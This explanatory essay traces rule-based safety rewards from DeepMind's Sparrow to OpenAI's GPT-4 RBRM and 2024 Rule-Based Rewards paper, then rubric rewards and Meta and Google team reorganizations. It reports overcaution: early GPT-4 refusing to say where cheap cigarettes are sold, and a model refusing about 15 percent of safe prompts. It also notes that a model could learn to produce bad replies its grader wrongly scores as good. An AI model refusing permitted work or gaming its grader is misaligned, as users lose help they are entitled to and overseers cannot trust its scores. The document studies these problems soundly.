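### What came from Anthropic and from Google

Sparrow was meant to be helpful, correct and harmless. DeepMind's researchers took these goals from Anthropic's *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, but replaced "honest" with "correct" because their methods did not address honesty directly. They also followed Bai and colleagues at Anthropic in applying reinforcement learning to a dialogue agent. Anthropic, however, had trained a single reward model on all its feedback and had not divided harm into rules for its raters. It also did not give its assistant outside evidence.

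Google had already asked raters about separate rules. LaMDA, a chatbot its researchers described in January 2022, had a list of safety objectives that Glaese and colleagues acknowledge their rules resemble. LaMDA's raters labeled violations of individual objectives, but Google did not use the separate labels when it trained the model to avoid violations or measured how often they occurred. It fine-tuned the model and ranked candidate replies, without reinforcement learning. DeepMind's main addition was to keep the judgments separate at every stage, from the raters' instructions to the reward. It also had raters try to make the model break one rule at a time, and trained the model on conversations with itself.

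Published papers account for most of this borrowing. DeepMind lists only its own comparisons as preference data, so it does not seem to have used Anthropic's public dataset. According to the acknowledgments, Deep Ganguli, an Anthropic researcher, commented on a draft. Irving, who had come from OpenAI, is a more direct connection. He co-wrote OpenAI's 2019 paper on fine-tuning language models from human preferences, and Sparrow's preference reward models have the same form as those in that paper.

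### Who built it

All 34 authors gave DeepMind as their affiliation. The contribution statement credits Amelia Glaese, Nat McAleese and John Aslanides with the rule reward model, and names Glaese and McAleese as technical leads. Six people did what it calls sociotechnical work, including curating the rules. One was Laura Weidinger, first author on the survey of language-model harms from which many of the rules came. Others ran the data collection, managed the project, or built the training infrastructure and the interface that raters used. Irving, McAleese and Lisa Anne Hendricks supervised.

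The statement has no heading for product management or a launch. It also doesn't name teams, so the evidence about which teams these people belonged to is indirect. VentureBeat describes Irving as a safety researcher, and DeepMind ended its announcement by inviting applications to its Scalable Alignment team. Sparrow was very probably a safety team's project with help from ethics researchers and engineers, though some contributors may have belonged to other groups. Senior management certainly knew about it, since Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, is an author and is listed in the statement as a research advisor.

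### Why Sparrow never became a product

DeepMind introduced Sparrow in September 2022 as a research model and proof of concept. Irving told VentureBeat that DeepMind had not deployed it because it had "a lot of biases and flaws of other types". Asked about business uses, he said the company was "not close to there".

OpenAI released ChatGPT two months later, and DeepMind's position changed. In January 2023 Hassabis told TIME that the company was considering a "private beta" of Sparrow some time that year. TIME wrote that DeepMind was delaying the release to work on features ChatGPT lacked, such as citing sources. But Sparrow had cited sources from the start, so perhaps DeepMind did not think it did so well enough. Sparrow could use only one short passage of evidence at a time and often copied from it word for word.

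The plan soon became less definite. In *Deepmind founder Demis Hassabis* (2023), an interview published in February, Ruth Fulterer asked Hassabis when people could try Google's competitor to ChatGPT. He said a beta version might come first, but he gave no date and did not mention Sparrow. In March, Axios' *AI leader says field's new territory is promising but risky* (2023) reported that a wider release was still expected that year. It attributed this to what Hassabis had told TIME, so it does not independently confirm that DeepMind still had this plan.

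By then Google had another chatbot, Bard. Google had reportedly given a team 100 days to build it as a competitor to ChatGPT, according to Quartz. In April the company combined DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, in a new unit that Google DeepMind (2023) presented as a way to speed up progress. Hassabis, who ran the new unit, explained the reasoning to Patel that summer in *Inside Google's big AI shuffle*, saying that the two groups could stop duplicating each other's work and that even a company of Google's size had to choose carefully what to back. Platformer's *Google unveils Gemini* reported that Google moved Bard to a version of Gemini when it launched the Gemini models in December.

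DeepMind does not appear to have explained publicly why the beta never happened. The most likely reason is that Google had no use for a second chatbot once it had committed to Bard and then to Gemini, which some of the Sparrow researchers later helped build. This is an inference from the timing, since Hassabis was not talking about Sparrow when he mentioned duplicated work. Safety concerns explain the decision not to release Sparrow in 2022 better than they explain its disappearance in 2023, since Hassabis had considered a limited release after Irving described its flaws. The computation needed to generate and score eight replies for each answer may also have counted against it.

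## OpenAI's rule-based rewards, from GPT-4 to the 2024 paper

DeepMind never released Sparrow to the public, but within six months of the Sparrow paper, OpenAI released GPT-4, which it had trained with a similar method. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) introduced a "rule-based reward model" (RBRM), which rewarded GPT-4 during training for following written rules about when and how to refuse. In July 2024, OpenAI published a more developed version called Rule-Based Rewards (RBR), with formulas, experiments and code.

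OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, hardware, data and training method, citing competition and safety. But it explained the safety training over several paragraphs and printed a sample of the written rules, so a rival could learn more about how OpenAI trained GPT-4 to refuse requests than about almost any other part of its training.

### GPT-4 as a classifier

OpenAI found that GPT-4, after ordinary RLHF, could be both too permissive and too cautious. An early version answered a question about making a bomb with an overview of the steps. An early version also declined to tell a user where to find cheap cigarettes, saying it could not help people obtain "illegal or harmful products". OpenAI thought such behavior could arise when its instructions to human labelers did not specify how to handle some cases.

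The RBRM is GPT-4 itself, working as a zero-shot classifier, which means that it follows written instructions without examples or further training. It reads the user's prompt (which OpenAI can leave out), the reply, and a rubric that a person has written. It then assigns the reply to a class. OpenAI's simplified example has four:

- a refusal in the desired style
- a refusal in an undesired style, such as an evasive or rambling one
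- a reply that contains disallowed content
- a safe reply that is not a refusal

During PPO, GPT-4 received extra reward for refusing prompts that asked for things like illicit advice and for answering prompts that OpenAI knew to be safe. OpenAI added this reward to the ordinary reward model's score.

The real rubrics were longer. OpenAI published one on extremism, with options from A to R. A reply earns an A only if it consists of an apology starting with "I" and a statement of inability to help. It must not contain the word "we", give reasons, or mention safety, laws or policies. OpenAI's own example of an improved refusal, to the bomb question, is longer than that. OpenAI also instructed the classifier to give its letter first and explain afterward. Because a language model writes one token at a time, the explanation cannot affect the choice, though it may help a person checking the rubric.

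Most of the training prompts came from customers who had consented to this use. OpenAI's models and human reviewers sorted the prompts into categories. OpenAI also had its models rewrite forbidden requests into acceptable ones that were otherwise as similar as possible, and used RBRMs to make sure GPT-4 answered these. This addressed the cigarette problem, since a model can't handle both versions correctly just by reacting to alarming words.

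The RBRM's reward sometimes conflicted with the original reward model's. OpenAI rewrote some of the conflicting preference data and computed RBRM weights to overcome the reward model's "undesired preferences", but it didn't publish how it calculated them. It also added synthetic refusals in the desired style to supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model writes, so GPT-4 had to produce some good refusals before PPO could make them more common.

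OpenAI reported that GPT-4 responded to disallowed requests 82 percent less often than GPT-3.5, and that it followed OpenAI's policies on sensitive requests, such as those about medical advice or self-harm, 29 percent more often. These figures measure all the mitigations together. Besides the RBRM, OpenAI had filtered erotic text out of the pretraining data, collected rankings from labelers who tried to get around the model's refusals, and added the synthetic examples. GPT-4 was also a more capable model to begin with. OpenAI did not report results for a GPT-4 trained without the RBRM, so the 2023 figures are evidence that it used the method in a product, but they provide almost no evidence of how much the method contributed.

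### From one rubric to many small questions

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) started from the same complaint about human labels and supplied the missing experiments. In one experiment, some annotators rating replies to self-harm requests preferred those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help users in other countries. Correcting such a preference usually means relabeling the data or collecting more. Constitutional AI already used a model's judgments instead of human labels, but Mu and colleagues thought that principles such as choosing the "less harmful" reply left too much for the model to decide.

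Their method starts with two written policies. The content policy defines which requests are unsafe. The version in the experiments covered erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm, and was much narrower than a real one would be. The behavior policy then assigns each category of request to one of three response types:

- **Hard refusal.** The model apologizes briefly and says that it can't help.
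- **Soft refusal.** The model acknowledges the user's distress and encourages them to seek help, but declines to give methods of self-harm.
- **Comply.** The model answers as helpfully as it can. This covers ordinary requests and also borderline ones, such as classifying a hateful text.

Mu and colleagues take both policies as given. Who should write them, and how, is outside the scope of their paper.

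Mu and colleagues had observed that language models are more accurate when asked a narrow question, such as whether a reply contains an apology, than when asked to rate the reply against a long policy. They therefore broke these policies into 21 true-or-false propositions about a reply, which the grader, a language model, evaluates. The propositions include that the reply contains a short apology, states an inability to comply, criticizes the user's request or values, or contains disallowed content. A hard refusal must contain an apology, and a judgmental remark makes any refusal unacceptable.

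For each proposition, the grader receives a prompt with the relevant policy and a few examples, and outputs yes or no. The proposition's value is the probability the grader assigns to "yes". The researchers also combined these values into probabilities for five classes, from "ideal" to "disallowed". Suppose only three propositions mattered for an ideal hard refusal, and the grader gave a reply 0.9 for containing an apology, 0.95 for stating inability and 0.1 for being judgmental. The reply's score for the ideal class would be 0.9 × 0.95 × (1 − 0.1), or about 0.77, before rescaling to make the five classes add up to 1. The proposition values and class probabilities are the method's features, written φ. There are 18 to 23 of them, depending on the response type.

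OpenAI's grader was a model fine-tuned only to be helpful, with no safety training, because such a model was more precise at labeling disallowed content.

The researchers used most of the human labeling to tune the grader's prompts. They generated 518 replies, marked by hand which propositions were true of each, and revised the prompts until the grader's answers mostly matched their own. The largest grader, a model of about GPT-4's size, was 93.6 percent accurate. The next size down was 74.8 percent accurate and the smallest 43.8 percent, which is worse than random guessing. These scores may be slightly too high, since they come from the same set of replies the researchers used for tuning. Even the largest grader was right only 83 percent of the time about whether a reply fully answered the request.

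A rival could quickly copy the propositions from the paper, but it would need a strong model to judge whether responses satisfied them. When Mu and colleagues used smaller graders, the models they trained stayed about as safe but refused more safe requests. The method also requires more than the figure of 518 suggests. OpenAI already had about 6,700 safety-related prompts, a moderation model to sort them, and a large set of human comparisons for helpfulness.

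### How the weights are fitted

During reinforcement learning, a reply c to a prompt p earns

R_tot(p, c) = R_rm(p, c) + Σ wᵢφᵢ(p, c).

R_rm is the score from an ordinary reward model trained, in the main experiments, only on helpfulness comparisons. Each feature φᵢ has a weight wᵢ, positive if the feature should raise the reward and negative if it should lower it. The rule-based reward is the sum of the weighted features.

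To find the weights, OpenAI needed replies whose correct ranking it already knew, so it had the helpful-only model write them to order. For a request that deserved a hard refusal, the model wrote one perfect refusal, two refusals with faults such as a judgmental tone, and one reply with the forbidden content. The policies determine how these should rank, so nobody has to compare them by hand. For every pair in which reply a should rank above reply b, the hinge loss is

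max(0, 1 + R_tot(p, b) − R_tot(p, a)).

The loss is zero only when the better reply scores at least 1 point higher than the worse one. For a request for malicious code, the ordinary reward model, trained only to reward helpfulness, might give a perfect refusal 0.2 and an unsafe answer 1.0. Without any rules, the loss is 1 + 1.0 − 0.2, or 1.8. If the rule terms add 1.5 to the refusal and subtract 1.0 from the unsafe answer, the totals become 1.7 and 0.0. The same calculation, 1 + 0.0 − 1.7, then gives −0.7, so the loss is 0. Smaller rule terms of +0.5 and −0.5 would give totals of 0.7 and 0.5. The refusal would rank first, but the loss would still be 0.8, so fitting would continue to widen the gap.

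Once the lead reaches 1, larger weights no longer reduce the hinge loss, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss used for ordinary reward models keeps falling slightly as the lead grows. In *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, the post that accompanied the paper, OpenAI explained that it wanted the rules to correct the reward model on safety without affecting the total reward more than necessary. The ordinary reward model could then still distinguish good writing from bad.

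Fitting the weights also puts the rules on the same scale as the ordinary reward, which DeepMind had done more crudely by normalizing both scores. OpenAI fits the weights to a particular reward model, so a new reward model needs new weights. With around 20 weights, the calculation takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. About 300 prompts per category were enough to keep errors low.

Mu and colleagues also tried setting the weights by hand, from +1 for the ideal class to −1 for disallowed content, and then multiplying those weights by ten. The hand-set weights generally led the model to refuse more safe requests, although they could also make it safer.

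### Did it work?

The main experiment compared three models of roughly GPT-4's size, trained on a much reduced mix of data. One learned only from helpfulness data, another also learned from safety comparisons by annotators who had been doing similar work for months, and the third used Rule-Based Rewards. Researchers on the team judged the replies without knowing which model had written them. By their count, the test contained 283 prompts that a model should answer and 70 that it should firmly refuse.

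| Model | Avoided unsafe content | Did not refuse safe prompts | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | 93.64% | 98.13% | 95.8 |
| Human safety data | 100% | 84.70% | 91.7 |
| Rule-Based Rewards | 97.27% | 97.01% | 97.1 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, an average that drops sharply if either is low. The model trained with Rule-Based Rewards (RBR) had the highest score. The model trained on human safety data was the safest, but it refused about 15 percent of safe prompts, including one about the best strategy for stealing a base in baseball. That was five times as many as the RBR model refused.

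The helpful-only model, which had no safety data, scored a higher F1 than the model trained on human safety judgments, because F1 counts an unnecessary refusal and an unsafe answer as equally bad. Few companies would weigh them equally for every kind of request, and anyone who cares much more about unsafe answers should prefer the model trained on human judgments. The RBR model's F1 was only 1.3 points above the helpful-only model's, with standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8.

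The helpful-only model looks much worse in a larger test on unsafe prompts. Mu and colleagues took 790 such prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and scored the replies with several automated tools. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, rated 14.3 percent of the helpful-only model's replies unsafe, compared with 4.8 percent for the model trained with Rule-Based Rewards and 1.2 percent for the one trained with human data. Rule-Based Rewards cut unsafe replies by about two-thirds, but left nearly four times as many as human data did.

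OpenAI's automated metric is less independent than Llama Guard because it uses the same propositions and the same kind of grader that supplied the reward. If the grader consistently rates a certain kind of bad reply as good, training can teach the model to write such replies, and the metric will count them as successes. Mu and colleagues acknowledged that errors could be correlated. They tested on prompts not used in training, converted the grader's probabilities into yes-or-no labels, and left out the fitted weights. These steps don't correct the grader's mistakes, so the human evaluation and Llama Guard are more trustworthy.

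The overlap does not seem to have distorted the main result. The automated metric ranked the three models in the same order as the human evaluators did, and its F1 for Rule-Based Rewards was lower than theirs, at 94.4. The grader didn't favor training on the rules when it assessed refusal style either. Among smaller models, it rated 76.7 percent of refusals ideal after training on the rules, compared with 93.8 percent after training on human data.

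The human data was a weaker baseline than it might have been. The first model trained on it refused every safe prompt in the evaluation. OpenAI had asked annotators for varied replies but had not told them how often to include a bad refusal of a safe request. Only a third of the safe prompts had one, so the reward model trained on three times as many good refusals as bad ones and learned to reward refusals in general. This happened even though safety comparisons made up only 1 percent of its training data. The researchers fixed the data by inserting refusals from a list of about 50, then trained the model that appears in the table.

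A better-designed collection might have done better still, but even a leading developer's team, with experienced annotators, noticed the mistake only after a full training run. With rules, the equivalent mistake is a badly worded question to the grader. A researcher can find it by checking the 518 labeled replies and fix it by editing a prompt. I think this is the strongest practical argument for the method, stronger than the F1 scores.

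A company can combine the two kinds of feedback. When Mu and colleagues added the rules to the reward model trained on human safety data, refusals of safe prompts fell by 16 percentage points in their medium-sized model, with a small loss of safety. Performance on four standard capability tests stayed about the same, so the method caused little of the "alignment tax" that had worried researchers in 2022.

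### What came from Sparrow

OpenAI acknowledged DeepMind's work both times. In 2023 it described RBRMs as related to the work of Glaese and colleagues on Sparrow and to that of Ethan Perez and colleagues, who had used one language model to find another's failures while Perez was at DeepMind. It also cited Sparrow immediately after the term "rule-based reward models". In 2024 Mu and colleagues singled out Sparrow as the work closest to theirs and listed three differences:

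- DeepMind relied on human judgments, and OpenAI relied on a language model's.
- OpenAI fitted weights to make sure that the combined reward ranked replies correctly, and DeepMind did not.
- OpenAI put the rules into reinforcement learning as directly as possible, without first turning them into training data for a reward model.

DeepMind also added a rule reward during reinforcement learning, which narrows the last difference. But its classifier had needed thousands of human labels. OpenAI's grader used a better language model, so it could follow a new instruction as soon as someone wrote it.

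OpenAI also changed the purpose of the rules. Most of Sparrow's rules name something a chatbot should not do, such as making threats, whereas OpenAI's describe how it should refuse, including the tone, and penalize refusing safe requests.

DeepMind's Sparrow paper is the most likely source of the idea, though the citations don't prove it. The similar names suggest a connection, and the dates are compatible with borrowing, since OpenAI began preparing GPT-4 for release in early August 2022 and DeepMind published Sparrow that September. However, the GPT-4 credits include former DeepMind staff who could have brought the idea with them.

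### Who put the rules into GPT-4

OpenAI's unusually detailed credits for GPT-4 list people by task. No heading mentions RBRMs, but there are headings for "Refusals" and "Model safety". The "Refusals" heading is the better guide to who worked on RBRMs, because OpenAI called them one of its main tools for "steering the model towards appropriate refusals".

The "Refusals" credit lists 14 people, including Johannes Heidecke and Chong Zhang, who jointly led the work on refusals and model safety; Jan Leike and Ryan Lowe, who jointly led alignment; and Tong Mu, later the first author of the RBR paper. Seven of the 14 are also credited for "Foundational RLHF and InstructGPT work", so they had already helped turn one alignment method into a product.

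The "Model safety" list is longer (26 names) and more mixed. It includes John Schulman, who led reinforcement learning and alignment for GPT-4 as a whole, and Teddy Lee, a product manager for human data. GPT-4's two product co-leads, Joanne Jang and Angela Jiang, are on neither list.

Six of the 2024 RBR paper's ten authors (Mu, Heidecke, Joshua Achiam, Andrea Vallone, Schulman and Lilian Weng) had worked on GPT-4's model safety, and three of them had also worked on refusals. The acknowledgments list Maja Trębacz, a co-author of the Sparrow paper, as a colleague. Her name is not in GPT-4's credits, so her presence at OpenAI can't explain how the method first reached that model.

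The receiving team was therefore most likely a safety team that worked inside the group training the product. Both headings are in the credits' section on reinforcement learning and alignment, and Barret Zoph, who led that section's training overall, appears under both. Weng and Vallone also held lead roles in deployment, Weng for applied research and Vallone for policy on detection and refusals. The credits list people by task, so they don't show who reported to whom.

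Unsafe answers concern a safety team, and a chatbot that won't discuss cigarettes or baseball annoys customers. A method that promised to reduce both problems would have been easy to justify to either safety or commercial staff. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that it had used Rule-Based Rewards in its safety work since the launch of GPT-4, including for GPT-4o mini, and that it planned to use them in future models. It evidently regarded the 2023 and 2024 versions as one method.

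OpenAI later changed its standard for a good response, introducing "safe-completion" training with GPT-5 in August 2025 to make the model as helpful as safety allows. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a user who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The user might be planning a celebration or building explosives, and the model can't be sure which. The short, apologetic refusal that scored highest in 2023 is a poor reply to someone planning a celebration.

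### Rubrics as rewards in 2025 and 2026

Mu and colleagues expected rules to be harder to apply to subjective tasks, such as writing a good essay. They suggested using rules for simple requirements, like avoiding slang, and human preferences for overall quality. Within about a year, other researchers were using written criteria to judge overall quality too.

Later papers usually cite *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), by Gunjal and colleagues, which used checklists to train models in medicine and science. A language model judges a reply against several criteria, and the results become the reward. This worked much better than asking a judge for a single rating on a scale. A program can check the answer to a math problem but not the quality of medical advice, and a checklist gives reinforcement learning a more definite signal than a general impression.

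Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the rubric reward as a weighted sum of scores on separate criteria, which has the same form as the rule term in OpenAI's formula. The main change is where the criteria come from. OpenAI wrote one set for each response type and applied it to thousands of prompts, while many newer methods use a different rubric for every prompt. The rubric for a question about chest pain might include a criterion about calling an ambulance, which would make no sense for a question about eczema. Gunjal and colleagues left the problem of learning the criteria's weights to future work, although OpenAI had published one way to do it the year before.

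Developers soon used the approach in released models. DeepSeek (2025) reported training DeepSeek-V3.2 on general tasks with a generative reward model and separate rubrics for each prompt. It cited nobody for this method in that passage. For reasoning and agent tasks it used rule-based rewards, but these rules check outcomes and are unrelated to OpenAI's propositions. *DR Tulu* (2025), on a model for long research questions, credits the general idea to Gunjal and colleagues and to another 2025 paper, by Viswanathan and colleagues, on checklists. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) credits the same two papers when it describes how reinforcement learning spread to open-ended tasks.

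*QUBRIC* (2026), a paper on designing questions and rubrics together, cites OpenAI's paper. Shan and Shao credit Mu and colleagues with showing that written rules can serve directly as rewards for safety and control, and say Constitutional AI pioneered the use of explicit principles to guide AI feedback. Their introduction does not mention Sparrow.

The citations support a connection between OpenAI's safety work and some of the research on rubrics, but they don't clearly link that work to DeepSeek's model. DeepSeek may have taken the idea from the 2025 papers, from OpenAI, or from neither. Teachers have long graded with weighted checklists, and once language models could apply one reliably, several groups could have thought of using the grade as a reward. The safety label did disappear, however. A researcher who learned about rubric rewards from the 2025 papers would know them as a way to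 train models on tasks that a program can't check, and might never learn that OpenAI had used a similar method to stop GPT-4 from explaining how to build a bomb.

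## How Meta and Google reorganized chat model training after ChatGPT

At OpenAI, the people who put written rules into GPT-4 most likely worked on safety inside the group that trained the product. But when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, neither Meta nor Google had one group that both trained a chat model and shipped it to customers. Each spent the next few years reorganizing teams to create one.

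The dates matter for working out who adopted a training method, because a researcher could work on chat models in two or three departments in as many years. The main changes were:

| Date | Company | Change | Effect on chat model training |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Google | The head of Google Assistant starts building Bard | A product team runs the chatbot, using a model that researchers had built |
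| February 2023 | Meta | Meta forms a product group for generative AI | The group trains models for Meta's apps |
| April 2023 | Google | Google Brain and DeepMind merge | Two sets of model builders become one |
| November 2023 | Meta | Meta breaks up its Responsible AI team | Reporting lines change; the effect on safety tuning is unclear |
| February 2024 | Google | Google DeepMind forms a safety and alignment organization | One group has explicit responsibility for Gemini's safeguards |
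| April 2024 | Google | Responsible-AI researchers join Google DeepMind | Reporting lines change; the effect on safety tuning is unclear |
| October 2024 | Google | The Gemini app team joins Google DeepMind | The app team moves closer to post-training |
| August 2026 | Google | Google DeepMind gets a new head, and Google announces that its responsibility team will leave | Model training stays; some safety testing goes elsewhere |

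### Meta's product group

In June 2022, almost six months before ChatGPT's release, Meta broke up its central AI organization. The company's chief technology officer said centralization had helped in some areas but made it hard to build AI deeply into products. Under what Meta (2022) called a decentralized structure, product groups took ownership of the AI systems they used. FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research lab, joined Reality Labs Research, and the Responsible AI team joined the Social Impact group. When ChatGPT appeared, Meta's AI researchers and the team that looked for harms in its AI systems were therefore in different parts of the company.

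On February 27, 2023, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced a "new top-level product group" for generative AI. Ahmad Al-Dahle, a vice president who had spent 16 years at Apple, led the group and reported to Chris Cox, Meta's chief product officer. According to Axios' *Meta revamps AI unit to get generative tech into products* (2023), Meta had researched generative AI extensively but had been more cautious than Microsoft and Google about using it in products. Zuckerberg's plans included chat in WhatsApp and Messenger, Instagram filters, new ad formats and, eventually, "AI personas".

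*Where Is Meta's Generative Play?*, an article DeepLearning.AI published a few months after the reorganization, described the group's job as training models to build into Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. It also suggested a reason for the change that had little to do with safety. OpenAI had succeeded with a focused team of hundreds, and other companies were replacing handfuls of researchers on separate projects with large teams of researchers and engineers.

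Fortune (2023) reported that the group would start with dozens of employees from teams across the company. The announcement did not name the researchers who would come from FAIR, but Hugo Touvron may have been one of them. He was first author of both the original LLaMA paper, which Meta published that February, and the Llama 2 paper in July, which listed its authors' affiliation as "GenAI, Meta". Axios reported that researchers doing longer-term and academic work would stay outside the product team.

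Meta therefore trained its first widely used chat model in a group whose stated task was to ship products. Some people in the group may still have cared mainly about safety, since a product group can hire safety researchers, and researchers who transfer from a lab keep the interests they had there.

### The end of Meta's Responsible AI team

Meta formed its Responsible AI team in 2019 to find problems in the company's approach to AI, such as training data that wasn't diverse enough, according to Startup Daily's *Not responsible*. Verdict's *Meta disbands Responsible AI team to focus more on generative AI* (2023) cited a November 2023 report by The Information that Meta had split up the team, moving most members to the generative AI group and some to the unit that builds AI infrastructure. TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team* added that Meta had laid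 off some members earlier in 2023.

Most of the coverage repeated The Information's report, so the number of articles adds little to the evidence. Meta's response is more useful because its spokesperson, Jon Carvill, did not deny the breakup. IBTimes UK's *Meta Splits Up Its Responsible AI Team* quoted him telling reporters that the former members would "continue to support relevant cross-Meta efforts on responsible AI development and use". Meta said it made the change because the new arrangement would scale better to future needs.

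Critics had grounds for suspicion because Meta had disbanded another team, Responsible Innovation, 14 months earlier, in September 2022. That team's roughly two dozen members, including engineers and ethics experts, helped product teams anticipate harm. Fortune (2022) reported that Meta planned to reassign most of them but did not guarantee everyone a job. TechTarget noted that Meta broke up the second team, in November 2023, just as governments were pushing harder for AI regulation.

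McKay, in *Meta Disbands Responsible AI Team*, acknowledged that the change might bring responsible-AI work closer to product development, but doubted that this could replace a dedicated team's oversight. Both could be true, since someone who joins the generative AI group has a better chance of influencing how a model is trained but now also works for a manager who has a product to launch. Whether the team's former members gained or lost influence depends on whether they could still delay a release, and a list of their new departments doesn't show that.

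Meta released Llama 2 four months before the team's breakup in November 2023, so the breakup cannot explain how safety training got into that model. At most, it affected later models. Accounts of the team's work describe looking for problems in AI systems, not training chat models, so there is no good reason to say that Meta moved an existing safety-tuning team into product that month.

### Google builds Bard in a hurry

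When ChatGPT came out, Google had LaMDA and DeepMind had Sparrow. ChatGPT's success reportedly led Google to declare a "code red" over the threat to its search engine. Google announced Bard on February 6, 2023, and Fortune (2023) noted that it ran on LaMDA.

Sissie Hsiao had 100 days to build Bard. She had worked on Search, Docs, Analytics and advertising before taking over Google Assistant in 2021, according to 9to5Google (2025). Google had put a product executive in charge of its response to ChatGPT, although researchers had built both of its earlier chatbots.

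Hsiao drew on staff from across the company. Search Engine Journal reported that Google was still reassigning people from various departments in late March, a week after it opened Bard to the public. In a memo that week, Hsiao put Amar Subramanya, a vice president of engineering for Assistant, in charge of Bard's engineering. Android Authority reported that his predecessor, Trevor Strohman, stayed on as an "Area Tech Lead". The memo shows that Assistant's managers were taking over Bard, but not how much of the model's fine-tuning they supervised and how much they left to the researchers who had built LaMDA.

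Bard's staff worked faster than their colleagues. In *Google's 'Wartime' Urgency to Chase ChatGPT Shakes Up Culture*, Victor described managers asking for "Bard speed", which meant that a legal review could start and finish in a day and that a feature that once took a quarter to prepare took a week. Some staff found this invigorating and others were startled. The story concerns legal reviews, which can be both fast and competent, and product features, so it does not show that Google cut corners on safety training.

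### The merger that left responsible AI behind

In April 2023 Google merged Google Brain, then part of Google Research, with DeepMind. Alphabet had already begun to treat DeepMind less like an independent company. In February it had announced that it would count DeepMind's spending as a corporate cost and stop listing DeepMind among its "Other Bets", the businesses less immediately important to the rest of the company.

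After the merger, researchers from two separate organizations built Google's models under Demis Hassabis, but the chatbot Bard remained in Knowledge & Information, the division responsible for Search and Maps, until October 2024. Google had renamed Bard Gemini that February (Liedtke, 2024).

The reorganization also left a lot of safety work outside the new unit. Google announced that the unit would build more capable systems "more safely and responsibly", but Fortune (2023) reported that responsible AI stayed in Google Research under James Manyika, alongside privacy, quantum computing and health. The new unit did have its own safety researchers, because DeepMind brought the people who had trained Sparrow. For the first year, though, Google's responsible-AI researchers and the people building Gemini reported to different executives.

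### Safety researchers move toward the models

In February 2024, Google created an organization inside Google DeepMind called AI Safety and Alignment. Anca Dragan, a computer science professor at the University of California, Berkeley, who had worked on safety at the self-driving car company Waymo, led it. WinBuzzer's *Google DeepMind Unveils New AI Safety and Alignment Organization* (2024) presented it as a rival to Superalignment, OpenAI's team for controlling future systems more capable than people.

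Dragan's organization also had work to do on the current product, so the comparison is only half right. According to Best of AI's *Google DeepMind forms a new org focused on AI safety* (2024), a summary of a TechCrunch report, the organization would develop safeguards for Gemini models. Its near-term goals were to prevent bad medical advice, protect children and avoid amplifying bias. DeepMind was already familiar with such problems, because training had failed to improve Sparrow's behavior on subjects including medical advice and stereotypes.

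Of Google's moves, this one is the most clearly connected to safety tuning, because it made a group whose stated task was preventing harm responsible for how a commercial chat model behaved. But Google announced the organization two months after it released the first Gemini models in December 2023, so any safety researchers who put preference training or rule-based feedback into those models did so on an earlier team.

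Google announced the next change on April 18, 2024 (Robson, 2024, *Google merges DeepMind and Research teams in latest AI push*). Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, moved the remaining model-building teams in Google Research to Google DeepMind. He wanted to put the work that used the most computing power in one place and give product divisions a single point of contact when they needed a model.

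Pichai also moved the Responsible AI teams out of Research "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled", as he told staff in *Building for our AI future*. Google had recently moved other responsibility teams to its central Trust and Safety department, where it was investing more in testing. Pichai said these changes would make it clearer who was accountable and improve feedback between models, products and users.

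His note gives a reason to think the researchers would have more contact with Gemini's developers, but he doesn't mention any new role in post-training. They could have kept writing evaluations after moving to the same department as the model builders. Without contribution statements naming them, the safest conclusion is that their reporting line changed and their opportunities improved.

### Did post-training move into product?

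In 2023, Meta set up a product group under its chief product officer and had it train the models. This fits quite well with the common description of post-training moving from research into product after ChatGPT. Google instead moved a product team into its research lab on October 17, 2024, when Pichai transferred Hsiao's Gemini app team from the Search division to Google DeepMind, where it reported to Hassabis.

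Pichai (2024), in *The AI opportunity*, gave several reasons for the move, including better feedback, faster deployment of new models in the app and momentum for the product. He also wrote that it would "make our post-training work proceed more efficiently". Executives seldom mention post-training when they explain a reorganization. His remark suggests that separating the app team from the lab had slowed this work. Perhaps both teams did some of the training, or what the app team learned from users was reaching the researchers too slowly.

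Bloomberg Law's *Google Adds Gemini Team to DeepMind in AI Streamlining Push* (2024) treated the Gemini team's move as another step in consolidating Google's AI groups. On the same day, Pichai moved the Assistant teams that worked on phones and home devices to the hardware division. Platformer's *Google shuffles the search deck* found the result less tidy and joked about Google's tradition of redundant, competing products.

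Meta and Google both put the people who trained chat models and the people who shipped them under the same executive. Meta brought model training into a product group, while Google moved the product team into Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind now made the models that Google sold and ran the app that consumers used, so it was no longer much like the lab that had built Sparrow and kept it private. Calling Google's change a move from product into research would therefore be misleading.

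These reorganizations made the affiliation on a paper less informative. In 2022, a DeepMind paper almost certainly came from researchers with no product to launch. By the end of 2024, "Google DeepMind" could mean Dragan's safety researchers, the engineers behind a consumer app, or people who had worked on responsible AI in Google Research. "GenAI, Meta" became similarly ambiguous once most of the Responsible AI team had joined the group.

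### Where the work sits in 2026

Meta also combined research and product in one organization. In June 2025 Zuckerberg put FAIR, the model-building teams and the AI product teams into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Alexandr Wang, who had until then run the annotation vendor Scale AI, became its head.

Google moved more teams into Google DeepMind, hoping to get research tools to outside developers sooner, according to Digital Watch's *AI teams merged into Google’s DeepMind for faster progress*. Josh Woodward replaced Hsiao as head of the Gemini app in April 2025.

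On August 5, 2026, Google announced that Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer and a 13-year veteran of the lab, would take over from Hassabis. Kavukcuoglu is responsible for Gemini model development, frontier research, and the Gemini app and developer teams. Hassabis became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. In their messages to staff, *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026), Pichai stressed the need to speed up and stay at the frontier. Hassabis wrote that Kavukcuoglu and other leaders had been in charge of the Gemini models "for a while", so the supervision of chat model training may have changed less than the titles did.

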